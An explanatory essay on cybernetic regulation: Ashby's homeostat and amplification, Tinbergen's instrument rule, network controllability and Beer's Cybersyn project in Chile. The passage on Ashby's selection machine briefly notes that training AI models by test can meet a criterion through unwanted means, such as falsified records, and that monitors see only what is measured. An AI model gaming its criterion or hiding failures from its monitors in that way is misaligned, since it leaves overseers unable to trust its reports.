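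Ashby called a system *reducible* if it consists of parts that work independently, at least in one direction, so that someone can adjust them more or less one at a time. He thought that most things on earth are like this, and that people take it for granted. Without reducibility, turning the page of a book might change the lights, start the table moving and alter the speed of the clock. He was less sure about social and economic systems. He saw reason to believe that they often split into smaller problems for a time, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

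### The homeostat

In March 1948, at Barnwood House Hospital, Ashby had completed the homeostat, a machine that found its own settings by trial and rejection. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit had a needle that could swing to either side, and the units acted on one another through their electrical connections. With some connections, all four needles returned to the centre after someone pushed one aside, but with others they swung to the ends of their range and stayed there.

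Four switches, each with 25 positions, determined the connections, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Each position brought in a resistor whose value Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. While the needles were away from the centre, a relay kept the switches stepping. Once the needles were stable at the centre, the relay switched off and the connections stayed as they were.

Ashby described this as selection by veto. If two machines affect each other, the pair can come to rest only when each is at rest under the conditions the other provides. The homeostat's needles could have rested at the ends of their range, but the switches could not rest while the needles were there, so the whole machine had to keep changing. Ashby chose the condition for stopping and did not have to know which combinations would meet it. If one combination in a hundred is stable, finding one takes a hundred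 random trials on average, and the result is a selection of 6.6 bits.

Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), compares the random resetting to mutation in evolution, saying that the homeostat survived if the new settings worked and expired if they didn't. The machine at Barnwood House did not expire after a bad setting but switched to another. An animal or an economy that searches this way has to survive its failed trials, and neither the veto nor the number of combinations makes those trials harmless.

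Ashby proved in general terms that if such a system settles down, the required condition holds. The proof does not guarantee that it will settle down, and it cannot if none of the available combinations is acceptable. Ashby also believed that isolated systems whose present state fixes their next one always go towards equilibrium, which the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* identifies as an overstatement. For example, some chaotic mechanical systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never come to rest.

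### Amplifying regulation

Chapter 14 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* begins with cranes. The driver moves a lever with one hand, and the crane lifts a load that no person could lift, with coal or oil supplying the additional energy. Ashby argued that regulation can be amplified in the same sense. The law of requisite variety rules out directly magnifying a regulator's capacity, but it allows a small regulator to bring a larger one into use.

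Ashby found examples in ordinary life. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve removes the stones from the soil. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a 1-bit selection. The secretary who then looks up the plumber's number selects it from 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

He also calculated the gain from a thermostat. If a bath's temperature needs raising or lowering 100 times a day, the corrections come to 36,500 bits a year. If making the thermostat requires 1,000 bits of selection from its owner, he gets about 36 times as much regulation in the first year as he put in, and he has no further design to do in the second.

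In a larger example, twenty men have to keep the temperature and humidity constant in two thousand rooms. They may fail if each man spends all day adjusting the controls of a hundred rooms. But if they work as mechanics and maintain two thousand air conditioners, they may succeed. The additional capacity comes partly from the people who designed and built the conditioners, and partly from the rooms, since each conditioner detects the temperature and humidity of its own room and the mechanics don't have to supply that information. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

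The size of the amplification depends on whose work is counted. In another of Ashby's examples, a man's equipment suffers from hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second. He cannot correct them by hand, so he orders a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue that also offers a television set and a frequency changer. Choosing one of the three items takes only 1.58 bits, but it solves his problem only because a manufacturer had already solved it. Ashby admitted that this dependence was blatant, and replied that a crane driver depends just as much on the power supply. His reply is fair when a stabiliser can be bought, but it does not help with a problem for which nobody has yet designed a machine.

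### Whether the machine serves the selector's aim

Ashby compared the sieve to a company whose directors appoint a personnel manager to choose its staff. In both cases, a small selection leads to a large one. But a sieve separates stones by size whoever holds it, while a manager may want to find jobs for his cousins. A bit of selection counts the same whether the job goes to the best applicant or to a cousin, so the amount of amplification does not indicate whom it benefits.

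Ashby's safeguard was the veto, which prevents the machine from stopping until it has met the selector's criterion. Krippendorff explains, in a definition of the intelligence amplifier, that the intelligence the machine amplifies comes from the choice of criterion and the machine's construction, and that the designer does not need to know all the alternatives the machine chooses among. This makes the method powerful, but it also means that the designer cannot check in advance whether every alternative that meets the criterion would be welcome.

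Ashby hoped that people would use the method to build a regulator with much more than human capacity and apply it to society's problems. As an example, he proposed searching for a form of social organisation that would be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of more than £500 a year. Inflation would eventually satisfy the condition on income, and deporting the unemployed would satisfy the one on unemployment. In both cases the theorem would hold and the machine would stop without achieving Ashby's aim. If the machine learned about crime from police records, it might also stop because the police had stopped recording assaults. That would break the theorem's assumption that the machine receives the signal "good" only when the condition really holds.

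A better criterion would rule out deportation, inflation and false records. But each extra condition is another selection the designer has to make, and the designer's capacity is limited too. The random search will determine whatever the criterion leaves open. The same is true of other kinds of selection by test, including the training of AI models.

The selector can also monitor the machine while it runs, which may take much less capacity than doing the work. Suppose that one in a thousand of the thermostat's 36,500 yearly corrections fails, independently of the others, and that the owner learns each time whether the correction succeeded. Each report carries about 0.011 bits, so the owner receives about 416 bits a year, compared with the 36,500 bits needed to make the corrections personally. But the reports cover only what somebody has arranged to measure, so directors who hear each month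 only how many vacancies the personnel manager has filled will not find out about the cousins.

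## Why one intervention cannot meet several targets, 1952 to 2015

Ashby measured a regulator by counting its possible responses. Economists and control engineers of the same period counted how many quantities a regulator could change independently. They counted an interest rate as one instrument, whether a central bank could set it at ten levels or ten thousand. A regulator with many possible responses can therefore still fail to meet several targets if those responses all change the same quantity.

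### Tinbergen's rule

Economists usually take a government's policies as given and use a model to work out the results. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen reversed this in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952). He started from the results a government wants (its *targets*) and solved the model's equations for the quantities the government can set (its *instruments*), such as tax rates. Since n independent equations generally need n unknowns, n independent targets need n independent instruments.

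Suppose that a government wants output to rise by 4% and prices by 1%, and that it can change only public spending. Each extra billion pounds raises output by 2% and prices by 1%. If g is the extra spending in billions, the government has to solve

2g = 4 (output)

g = 1 (prices)

The government would have to spend two billion to meet its output target and one billion to meet its price target, so no level of spending meets both. Whatever it spends, output rises by twice as much as prices. On a graph of output against prices, every result it can reach lies on one line, and the point that meets both targets is not on that line.

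Now let it change the interest rate as well, and suppose that each rise of one point lowers both output and prices by 1%. With r for the rise in points, the equations become

2g − r = 4

g − r = 1

and the solution is three billion of spending and a rise of two points. Neither instrument belongs to one target. If the government decided to accept a 2% rise in prices, with output as before, it would have to cut the extra spending to two billion and leave the interest rate alone, so both settings would change.

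A second instrument helps only if it moves the targets in different proportions from the first. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, give the full condition: the government needs at least as many instruments as targets, and the instruments must be linearly independent. A tax cut that raised output by 1% and prices by 0.5% would move the economy along the same line as spending, so the two policies would count as one instrument. An instrument also stops helping when it reaches its limit. To raise output by 4% and prices by 3%, this government would have to cut the interest rate by two points, which it cannot do if the rate is 1% and cannot go below zero.

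Tinbergen's rule gives the number of instruments needed to reach any combination of targets, but some combinations need fewer. If an extra billion of spending raises output by 2% and prices by 1%, a government that wants 4% more output and 2% higher prices can get both with spending alone. The same is true of regulation. An extra billion of spending completely offsets a slump in demand that lowers output by 2% and prices by 1%. But an oil shortage lowers output while raising prices, so spending can correct one only by making the other worse. One instrument is enough for two essential variables if disturbances always move them in the same ratio as the instrument does.

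A government with too few instruments to meet all its targets can still get as close to them as possible, which is partial regulation. Acocella and colleagues credit this approach to Henri Theil, who replaced fixed targets with a cost function. If the cost is the sum of the squared misses on the two targets, the government that controls only spending should choose 1.8 billion, which raises output by 3.6% and prices by 1.8%. If it gives the squared miss on prices four times the weight, it should choose 1.5 billion, which raises output by 3% and prices by 1.5%. The weights affect which target it misses by more.

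All these calculations assume that the economy doesn't react to being governed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected that people form expectations about policy and change their behaviour accordingly, so the coefficients would shift as soon as a government relied on them. Acocella and colleagues accept this objection to Tinbergen's own version, but they also apply the counting rule to contests between several decision-makers. If a central bank has enough independent instruments for all its targets and a trade union does not, the union cannot influence a target they share. If both have enough instruments but want different rates of inflation, no equilibrium exists, because inflation cannot match both rates.

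### When the effect of an instrument is uncertain

The coefficients are also estimates. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how far a policymaker should use an instrument whose effect is uncertain. Let G be the gap between the present state and the target, and x the size of the action. Each unit of action closes one unit of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared miss is then

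(G − x)² + 0.25x²

The left-hand part is the average shortfall, which shrinks as x approaches G. The other part is the scatter that the action introduces, which grows with x. The sum is smallest at x = G/1.25 = 0.8G, so the best setting closes 80% of the gap on average.

For example, suppose the gap is ten units and the action is equally likely to be 50% weaker or 50% stronger than expected. An action of ten units then ends five units short or five over. An action of eight moves the system by four or twelve units, so it ends six short or two over, and the average squared miss falls from 25 to 20. The best action gets smaller as its effect becomes more uncertain. If the effect per unit of action had a standard deviation of 1, the best action would be five units, half the gap.

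A regulator that repeatedly leaves a fifth of the gap open may be able to close it and be right not to, so an observer cannot infer a lack of capacity from the shortfall. France's central bank, the Banque de France, notes that Brainard's argument covers only uncertainty about the instrument. Other shocks that arrive whatever the policymaker does add to the average miss, but they don't change the best action if they are unrelated to the instrument's strength.

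Brainard also found that a policymaker should generally use all the available instruments, even for a single target. Suppose there are two, each with a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that their errors are unrelated. The best plan uses each to close four-ninths of the gap. For the gap of ten units, the average squared miss falls from 20 with one instrument to about 11 with both. Spare instruments are therefore useful under uncertainty, which Tinbergen's minimum count leaves out.

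In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, John Williams, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, instead recommended using the least uncertain instrument fully before turning to others. This is right if policymakers know exactly what that instrument does, because adding another would only make the outcome less certain. If both instruments are uncertain for unrelated reasons, dividing the adjustment between them works better.

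Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, acknowledged that later economists had found many exceptions to Brainard's caution. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) found that, in a model of the Australian economy, uncertainty about the coefficients called for somewhat stronger action against most shocks. The Banque de France describes a case in which caution is counterproductive because people anticipate it. Firms that expect inflation raise their prices, which adds to the inflation the bank has to fight.

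Suppose a shock adds four points of inflation, each point of expected inflation adds another point, and the central bank always offsets 80% of the inflation it faces. If firms expect one point to remain, the bank faces five points and offsets four, leaving the one that firms expected. The bank has acted as strongly as one that removes the whole original shock, yet inflation ends one point above target. A cautious thermostat avoids this problem because the temperature of the water doesn't depend on expectations. The Banque de France adds that when people take time to understand a shock, a central bank can begin cautiously, but it must eventually set the rate it would have set without the uncertainty.

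### Kalman's test

In Tinbergen's equations the government sets its instruments once. In a system that changes over time, a single instrument can achieve more, because it can push one way now and another way later. Control engineers write such a system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the states of the system's parts, or *nodes*, u lists the inputs, the matrix A gives the effect of each node on the others, and B gives the nodes that the inputs enter. The system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time.

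In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman found a test for this. For a system of N nodes, write out the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank N, meaning that its columns point in N independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the system directly. Those of AB are the directions these pushes take after passing along one link, those of A²B after two links, and so on. A person balancing a stick on one palm can control both the position and the speed of the top of the stick through a single input, the position of the hand. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, confirm that the matrix for this system, in its simplified linear form, has rank two.

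One input is not always enough, even for a very small network. Liu and Barabási work through one with three nodes, in which node 1 drives node 2 at rate a and node 3 at rate b:

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = a·x₁

dx₃/dt = b·x₁

The quantity b·x₂ − a·x₃ changes at the rate b·a·x₁ − a·b·x₁, which is zero whatever the input is. If a is 2, b is 1 and everything starts at zero, x₂ is always twice x₃. This is the same difficulty the government has with output and prices. Kalman's matrix has the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, a, b) and (0, 0, 0), which give only two independent directions for three nodes. Adding a second input at node 2 supplies the column (0, 1, 0) and makes the system controllable. A second input at node 3 would also make it controllable.

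If node 1 drove node 2 and node 2 drove node 3, one input would be enough. The signal would reach node 3 through an extra link, so an operator could use timing to move nodes 2 and 3 separately. In the original network, both nodes receive the same signal and respond in a fixed ratio, so timing makes no difference.

### Driver nodes

Kalman's test requires the strength of every link, which nobody knows for most large networks. Finding the fewest inputs by trial would also require testing 2ᴺ − 1 sets of nodes. Liu, Slotine and Barabási avoided both problems in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They built on a result from the 1970s that uses only a map of the links to determine whether a system is controllable for almost all possible link strengths.

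Their method is to select as many links as possible, subject to the rule that no two selected links start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node at which no selected link ends is a *driver node* and needs an input of its own. In the three-node network both links start at node 1, so only one can be selected. That leaves two driver nodes, node 1 and either node 2 or node 3. In a chain, every link can be selected and only the first node needs an input. (If links end at all the nodes, the network still needs one input.)

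Liu and colleagues applied this to 37 real networks. The table gives the smallest and largest share of driver nodes for five kinds:

| Kind of network | Networks | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | 4 | 75% | 97% |
| Food webs | 4 | 27% | 54% |
| Trust between people | 5 | 5% | 67% |
| Calls and messages between people | 3 | 20% | 43% |
| Contacts within an organisation | 4 | 1% | 4% |

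The gene networks needed separate inputs to about 80% of their nodes, while several of the social networks needed them to very few. The researchers had thought that gene networks might have evolved to be easy to control and that social networks might resist control.

The share of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links enter and leave each node. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept those numbers, the share hardly changed. In the largest yeast network, it was 96.5% before and after. When they rewired the same network without keeping the numbers, the share fell to 8.3%. Sparse networks in which a few nodes have most of the links need the most inputs. For example, full control of a hub and a thousand followers with no other links takes a thousand inputs, for the same reason as in the three-node problem.

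The method gives low figures for organisations, including a single driver node for a manufacturing company with 77 people and 2,228 links between them. This does not mean that one employee could run the company, because the calculation assumes that people respond to one another in fixed proportions, and that whoever sends the signal can work out the right signal and make it as strong as necessary.

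In 2011 Müller and Schuppert raised a different objection, to the high figures for genes. Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka had turned mouse skin cells into stem cells in 2006 by adding four genes, which is hard to reconcile with a need to control 80% of the network. Liu and Barabási answer that moving a system within a restricted set of states takes fewer inputs than moving it to every possible state. Once a cell reaches the stem cell state, it keeps itself there, so the experimenters only had to push the skin cell far enough for its own workings to settle the activity of its thousands of other genes. Full control would include combinations of gene activity that no living cell has ever had, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to what a doctor would need.

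The results also depend on whether the model includes each node's own dynamics. If node 3 in the small network also affects itself, for instance because its level decays over time, Kalman's matrix gains a third independent column, and an input at node 1 controls the whole network. If every node affects itself, each can be matched with itself, and the method of Liu and colleagues always gives one driver node. Proteins break down in cells, so a model of a gene network that included their decay would need only one signal, rather than separate signals for about 80% of the nodes.

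*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that the theorem counts independent signals, and that in this case the one signal has to be connected to all the nodes. Using a single signal saves little if it must be wired to four thousand genes. Decay separates two nodes only if it affects them differently. If nodes 2 and 3 decay at exactly the same rate, b·x₂ − a·x₃ shrinks at that rate too, and no input at node 1 can influence it.

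### Chosen targets and the cost of reaching them

Few people want to control every variable of a system. Commault, van der Woude and Frasca (2019) observe in *Functional target controllability of networks* that a car has hundreds of variables, but the driver cares mainly about speed and direction and controls them with an accelerator, a brake and a steering wheel. Controlling only a chosen set of nodes is called *target control*. It uses Kalman's test, but the matrix keeps only the rows of the chosen nodes, and its rank must equal the number of those nodes. In the three-node network, one input at node 1 can bring nodes 1 and 2 to any pair of values, but it cannot do this for nodes 2 and 3 because their rows are multiples of each other. The number of inputs a regulator needs therefore depends on which nodes it must control, as well as on how many.

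Commault and colleagues also distinguish reaching a point from following a path. In a water bath, for example, a single input heats or cools a metal jacket, which in turn heats or cools the water. An operator can bring the jacket to 30 °C and the water to 37 °C at noon by overheating the jacket beforehand and then cooling it fast. But the jacket then draws heat from the water, so the operator cannot hold both temperatures there, let alone make each follow its own schedule. To make several targets follow any chosen paths, a regulator needs at least as many inputs as targets, as in Tinbergen's rule. In regulation, the path is usually what matters. For example, a drug that would eventually bring a patient's blood pressure to the right value is useless if the pressure first reaches a fatal level.

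A state that is reachable in theory may also require impractically large inputs. Suppose that nodes 2 and 3 receive node 1's signal with equal strength and decay at rates of 1.00 and 1.01 per hour. The network passes Kalman's test for controllability. But to get the two nodes one unit apart within an hour, starting from zero, the input has to keep them at an average of more than a hundred units, because only the 0.01 difference in their decay rates separates them. Control theorists usually measure the effort, or *energy*, by adding up the squares of the inputs, so an input a hundred times as large takes ten thousand times the energy. Few real systems would still follow the same linear equations at such levels.

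Duan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks*, cite earlier work in which the energy needed for control rose exponentially with the number of target nodes. They calculate that controlling only part of a network can reduce this energy by several orders of magnitude, and that the energy can vary by as much between different sets of the same number of targets. In one of their networks, with three nodes and one input, about 65% of the final states at a given distance from the start required more than three-quarters of the maximum energy.

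Adding inputs reduces the energy needed to control a network. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that this energy depends strongly on the number of driver nodes, and that the amount required is practical if inputs drive every node directly. The smallest set of driver nodes is therefore seldom the best choice for an engineer.

### Instruments and variety

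Counting instruments and counting variety give the same answer in one simple case. Suppose that disturbances can independently put each of n targets at any of s levels, and that the regulator has m instruments with s settings each. There are sⁿ disturbances and sᵐ responses, so by Ashby's r/c bound at least sⁿ⁻ᵐ outcomes remain. In bits, that is

(n − m) × log₂ s

If there are n targets with s levels each and m instruments with s settings each, every instrument short of n leaves at least log₂ s bits of variety in the outcomes. The bound falls to zero when m equals n. Suppose the targets are output and prices, each with ten levels, and the only instrument has ten settings. There are then a hundred possible disturbances and ten responses, so at least ten outcomes remain. An instrument that affected only output could reach this minimum by holding output steady and leaving the ten price levels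 as they were.

The two counts give different results when an instrument has more settings. If the government's spending dial has a thousand settings, it has ten times as many responses as there are disturbances, so Ashby's bound no longer rules out perfect regulation. But spending still moves output and prices in the ratio two to one, so it can never change output minus twice prices. If disturbances can put output and prices each at any whole number from 0 to 9, this quantity takes 28 different values, from −18 to 9. At least 28 outcomes therefore remain, however finely the government can adjust its spending.

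A policy can also meet Tinbergen's requirement of as many independent instruments as targets and still fail, because the requirement assumes that instruments can take any value. Two on-off switches, one for output and one for prices, meet this requirement for two targets. But they allow only four responses to the hundred disturbances, so at least 25 outcomes remain.

Finer settings would help the switches but not the spending dial, which needs a second instrument. The same is true of a drug's dose, and of a single correction to an AI model that can be made stronger or weaker but always changes the model's behaviour in the same direction.

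## Stafford Beer and the attempt to regulate Chile's economy, 1959 to 1973

In Tinbergen's equations, the government knows how each of its instruments affects its targets, but the head of a large company must manage thousands of changing quantities and has reliable equations for very few of them. Stafford Beer, a British consultant who had headed cybernetics and operations research at United Steel, tried to turn Ashby's law into a way of organising such companies. He sketched a "cybernetic factory" in *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), and between 1971 and 1973 he applied his method to Chile's nationalised industries under the socialist president Salvador Allende.

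### Attenuation and amplification

A manager who faces more variety than they can handle can reduce the variety that reaches them, which Beer called *attenuation*, or extend what their decisions can do, which he called *amplification*. A monthly sales total attenuates variety by replacing ten thousand sales with one number. A rule about refunds amplifies the manager's decision, because the manager writes it once and the staff use it to settle thousands of cases.

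In *Brain of the Firm* (1972, later extended), Beer described how a democracy reduces the variety that reaches its government and adds variety to the government's decisions. No cabinet could listen to every citizen, so parties, constituencies and fixed terms of office reduce millions of opinions to a few hundred representatives and an occasional vote. The cabinet's decisions are also too general to fit each citizen, so civil servants apply them case by case. Beer thought television had upset this balance, because the government could now speak to every home daily while the public could still reply only at elections.

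Attenuation can also go too far. By 1973 corruption in Chile's trading agencies had become a public scandal, and Allende had one official, whom everybody considered honest, make all decisions on foreign trade. This blocked most corrupt deals, but also most honest ones. Beer was trying to sell Chilean wine, fish and pig iron in Europe, and in May 1973 he had to leave Chile without the letters of authorisation he needed, partly because the official was abroad on other negotiations.

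Beer often used "variety" more loosely than Ashby did. He once estimated that the government needed two and a half times as much variety as it had, because it had the support of 40% of the nation and needed to reach all of it. This is a ratio of people, whereas Ashby's inequality applies to numbers of distinguishable possibilities. Beer's method therefore has to be judged by its results rather than by Ashby's proof.

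### The viable system model

Beer's plan for an organisation, the *viable system model*, takes the human nervous system as its pattern. It has five functions, which he believed any organisation needs in order to survive. In a textile company with ten mills, they would work like this:

- **System One** is the mills themselves, which make the cloth and deal with their own problems.
- **System Two** coordinates the mills, so that they don't all order the same dye one week and cancel it the next.
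- **System Three** is the director of operations, who runs the company from day to day and divides its resources among the mills.
- **System Four** looks outwards and ahead, at new machinery or a change in fashion. Beer found that most firms had no such department.
- **System Five** decides what the company is for and settles conflicts between present needs and future plans.

If a loom breaks, the mill repairs it and the director never hears about it. Head office therefore needs only enough capacity to handle the problems that the mills cannot solve. The arrangement resembles Ashby's two thousand air conditioners, each of which regulated its own room.

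The model repeats at every level. Each mill has its own five functions, and so does each department within it. The company is in turn one unit of an industrial sector, the sector one unit of national industry, and industry one unit of the state. Chile turned out to have too many sectors for one level to oversee, and an extra level of four branches soon appeared between the sectors and the top. Beer thought the reason for the extra level was probably political, but that the change was sound.

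Each extra level also summarises the figures again. If all ten mills normally run at 75% of capacity and one drops to 45%, the company's average drops only to 72%, which may look like an ordinary bad day.

### The alarm signal

Beer's remedy was an alarm he called *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Normally, each level receives only combined figures from the level below. If a mill has a serious problem and does not solve it within an agreed time, the mill's own figure goes unaveraged to the next level. If that level also fails, the alarm rises again, and can in principle reach a minister. Beer said that this would be a disgrace, because it would mean every level of management below had failed.

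The alarm goes off automatically, even if a manager is too proud, lazy or corrupt to ask for help, but the manager can prevent it by sending a false figure.

Beer wanted the public to have a similar channel. People watching a political broadcast would turn a knob to any point between unhappy and happy, and a meter in the studio would show the total. Since viewers weren't answering a question, nobody could slant the results through its wording. Beer's son built ten of these devices, and the project tested them on an audience of about fifteen friends. The friends soon learned to rig the meter, and plotted to confuse the lecturer by switching between approval and disapproval. The lecturer could not tell from a single total whether the audience disliked the talk or was enjoying a joke.

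### Building Cybersyn

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer and senior manager at Chile's state development agency, CORFO, wrote to Beer for advice. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other private companies, and was struggling to manage them. National statistics took six months to collect. Beer arrived in November, and within about ten days the group had a plan and Allende's approval. Medina (2006) tells the history of the project, called Cybersyn, in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*.

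The plan had four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages to one another, would connect the factories to Santiago. A program called Cyberstride would check the factories' figures for signs of trouble. A simulation of the economy called CHECO would let planners try out policies, and an operations room would display the results to the people making decisions. Chile already had a telex network for tracking satellites, but the project could get time on only one mainframe computer.

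Engineers visited each plant, drew a chart of its operations and chose a few quantities to report. These included stocks of raw materials and finished goods, any process likely to become a bottleneck, and absenteeism, which Beer used as a rough measure of morale. He found ten or a dozen quantities per plant sufficient, while Medina gives the number as about five.

Beer turned each quantity into ratios so that a cannery and a cement works could use the same program. Suppose a mill weaves 600 metres of cloth in a day. It could weave 800 with its present machines and staff, and 1,000 with investment to remove its bottlenecks. Its *productivity* is 600/800, or 0.75. Its *latency*, the share of its potential that it could achieve now, is 800/1,000, or 0.80. Multiplying the two gives its overall *performance*, 0.60. A ratio to two decimal places has about a hundred possible values, so a dozen ratios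 carry at most about 80 bits a day.

Beer described this as regulation in real time, but each firm could report only once a day, and the staff in Santiago had to keep reminding managers to do it. Delays on the first computer exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one. From late 1972 Allende received a daily report on the economy based on figures several days old. That was far better than a delay of six months, but by then a mill would already know about a problem such as a broken loom.

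Accounts of how many firms took part differ widely. Medina, citing Allende's message to Congress of May 1973, reports that the system by then included, to some degree, 26.7% of the nationalised firms, more than a hundred companies that earned half of the sector's revenue. Beer claims about 400 enterprises, some 70% of the nationalised economy, by the last months of 1972. Part of the gap may come from counting firms that had a telex link but whose figures the software did not yet monitor. Beer reports that in July 1972 the software was routinely processing thirty indices, enough for about three plants.

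### How the software found abnormal figures

Cyberstride first checked whether a new figure was plausible given earlier ones for the same quantity, using an initial sample of about sixty. It then calculated the ratios and applied a forecasting method that the British statisticians Harrison and Stevens had published in December 1971. The method assesses whether an unusual figure reflects chance variation, a single error, a lasting jump to a new level, or the start of a trend. It also becomes more sensitive as soon as it detects a possible change.

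A simplified case shows how the program separates an error from a lasting drop. The mill's productivity averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one day it reports 0.60. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to a single error and a lasting drop to 0.60. It then has to wait for the next day's figure to distinguish them. A figure of 0.62 would be about 27 times as probable after a lasting drop as after an error, so it would raise the probability of a lasting drop from 50% to 96%. A return to 0.74 would be similarly strong evidence of an error.

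The program was meant to discard figures that stayed within their normal range. If it detected a change, it was supposed to alert the plant first and allow it time to respond. The engineers were to agree a recovery time for each index with the people who worked in the plant, and the next level would receive the alarm only after that time had passed. A short recovery time brings help sooner but leaves the plant little independence, while a long one lets a real problem get worse.

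The software needed a lot of adjustment. A consulting firm in London wrote a temporary version that produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, but setting up eight indices still took a week in May. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), an online notebook that assesses the project using Medina's later book, finds that the warnings arrived too late to stop problems from becoming serious, and that this gave busy managers little reason to send their figures promptly.

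### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 truck owners, shopkeepers and professional associations went on strike against the government, and much of the country's transport stopped. Flores set up an emergency centre next to the telex room, with separate desks for transport, food and other needs. Within a day it was handling 2,000 messages a day. Two members of Beer's group organised the sorting, so that urgent messages went straight to someone who could act and the rest were used to build a general picture of the situation.

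An official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. According to Americas Quarterly, the network helped the government find out who remained loyal and guide the trucks into Santiago along the roads that were still open. It helped the government match the trucks it already had to the places that needed them, which raises the mutual information in Ashby's inequality.

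Beer quotes a senior minister as saying the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without these tools. But the strike ended in a political compromise that brought senior officers into the cabinet. *Project Cybersyn* concludes that the network gave the government more time and a better bargaining position, and that neither Cyberstride nor the operations room seems to have contributed.

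Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect. The strike cut industrial output by about 9%. Edwards used a model of twenty sectors to predict how badly the strike would affect each, and found that the four to which the government had given priority did an average of 17 index points better than predicted. The evidence is weak, because about one in ten random choices of priority sectors would have produced as large an advantage over the rest. The protection was also concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so the telex network may not have been the cause. Food and drink, which needed the most coordination, gained no measurable protection from priority status.

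### What the coup left unfinished

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. They tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled its operations room. The four parts had reached very different stages:

| Part | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|
| Telex network | In regular use, and extended to ministries and the central bank |
| Cyberstride | Running for some firms, with slow warnings |
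| CHECO | Experimental, and its own team did not trust the results |
| Operations room | A working prototype that never went into service |

The operations room became the best-known part of Cybersyn because of its seven futuristic chairs and wall of screens. The screens showed slides of charts, all of which designers drew by hand, and had no connection to the computer. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the whole project a masterful branding effort, a description that fits the room better than the telex network.

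The coup makes it impossible to know whether more computer time would have made the warnings useful, or whether workers, whose training programme had barely begun, would have learned to use the system. But some problems were already visible. In April 1973 Tomás Kohn, who worked on the textile models, wrote that he had not seen a single manager really motivated by the central idea. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, all work on Cybersyn stopped when the manager who supported it left.

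### Central command or local autonomy

Critics saw Cybersyn as a tool for dictatorship. In January 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* compared it to Orwell's Big Brother, and two British publications criticised it as too centralised. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems.

Beer replied that the computing was in Santiago only because Chile could not afford a computer for each factory. Plants were to receive their own warnings first, and higher levels would see only combined figures unless a plant did not recover in the time allowed. A plant could also add its own indices without telling anyone what they measured. He argued that this gave each level as much freedom as the survival of the whole allowed.

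These protections depended on the staff in Santiago following the procedure, but the staff did not follow it. *Project Cybersyn* reports, citing Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), that they alerted the firm, CORFO's telex room and the project's director at the same time. The head of the computing team recalled sending results to the telex room without notifying the factory managers. The critics were therefore right about the risk, though Beer had not intended it. A computer in each plant would have been a stronger protection, because the raw figures could have stayed in the plant. Beer himself warned in April 1973 that if others took the system apart, its tools "could become instruments of oppression".

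### Choosing what to ignore

Beer expected tens of thousands of figures a day, more than anyone could read, so they had to be filtered. But every filter that saves attention also discards information. Suppose a simple filter raises an alarm whenever a figure is more than two standard deviations from its average. With 10,000 indices and nothing wrong, it would raise about 455 false alarms a day. Moving the limit to three standard deviations cuts these to about 27. But if the mill's productivity then drops permanently from 0.75 to 0.65, its figures will cross the limit on only about one day in six. Combining several days' figures, as Cyberstride did, eases this trade-off, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one problem.

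The engineers' bigger choice, made before the software ran, was what to measure. Cybersyn's figures were mostly about production, while inflation, hoarding, shortages and political conflict were causing more and more of the damage. The index closest to a measure of unrest was absenteeism, which rises only after people have stopped coming to work. Beer's model of the economy treated the distribution of goods as a link between industry and its customers, with no management of its own to monitor, and the October strike hit distribution. By December he had proposed a new level that put distribution and local communities alongside industry. His colleagues adopted the idea in their discussions but did not reorganise anything.

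## What a regulator has to know, 1970 to 2025

Cybersyn's engineers drew a chart of each plant before choosing what to measure in it. Designers of regulators generally treated models of this kind as useful but optional. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that they were necessary. Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thought the proof would also show what a brain must do, since a brain regulates its owner's survival. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

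### The good regulator theorem

The theorem uses a version of Ashby's game. The system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine the outcome Z. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator may choose at random, so a full description of it gives the probability of each response in each state.

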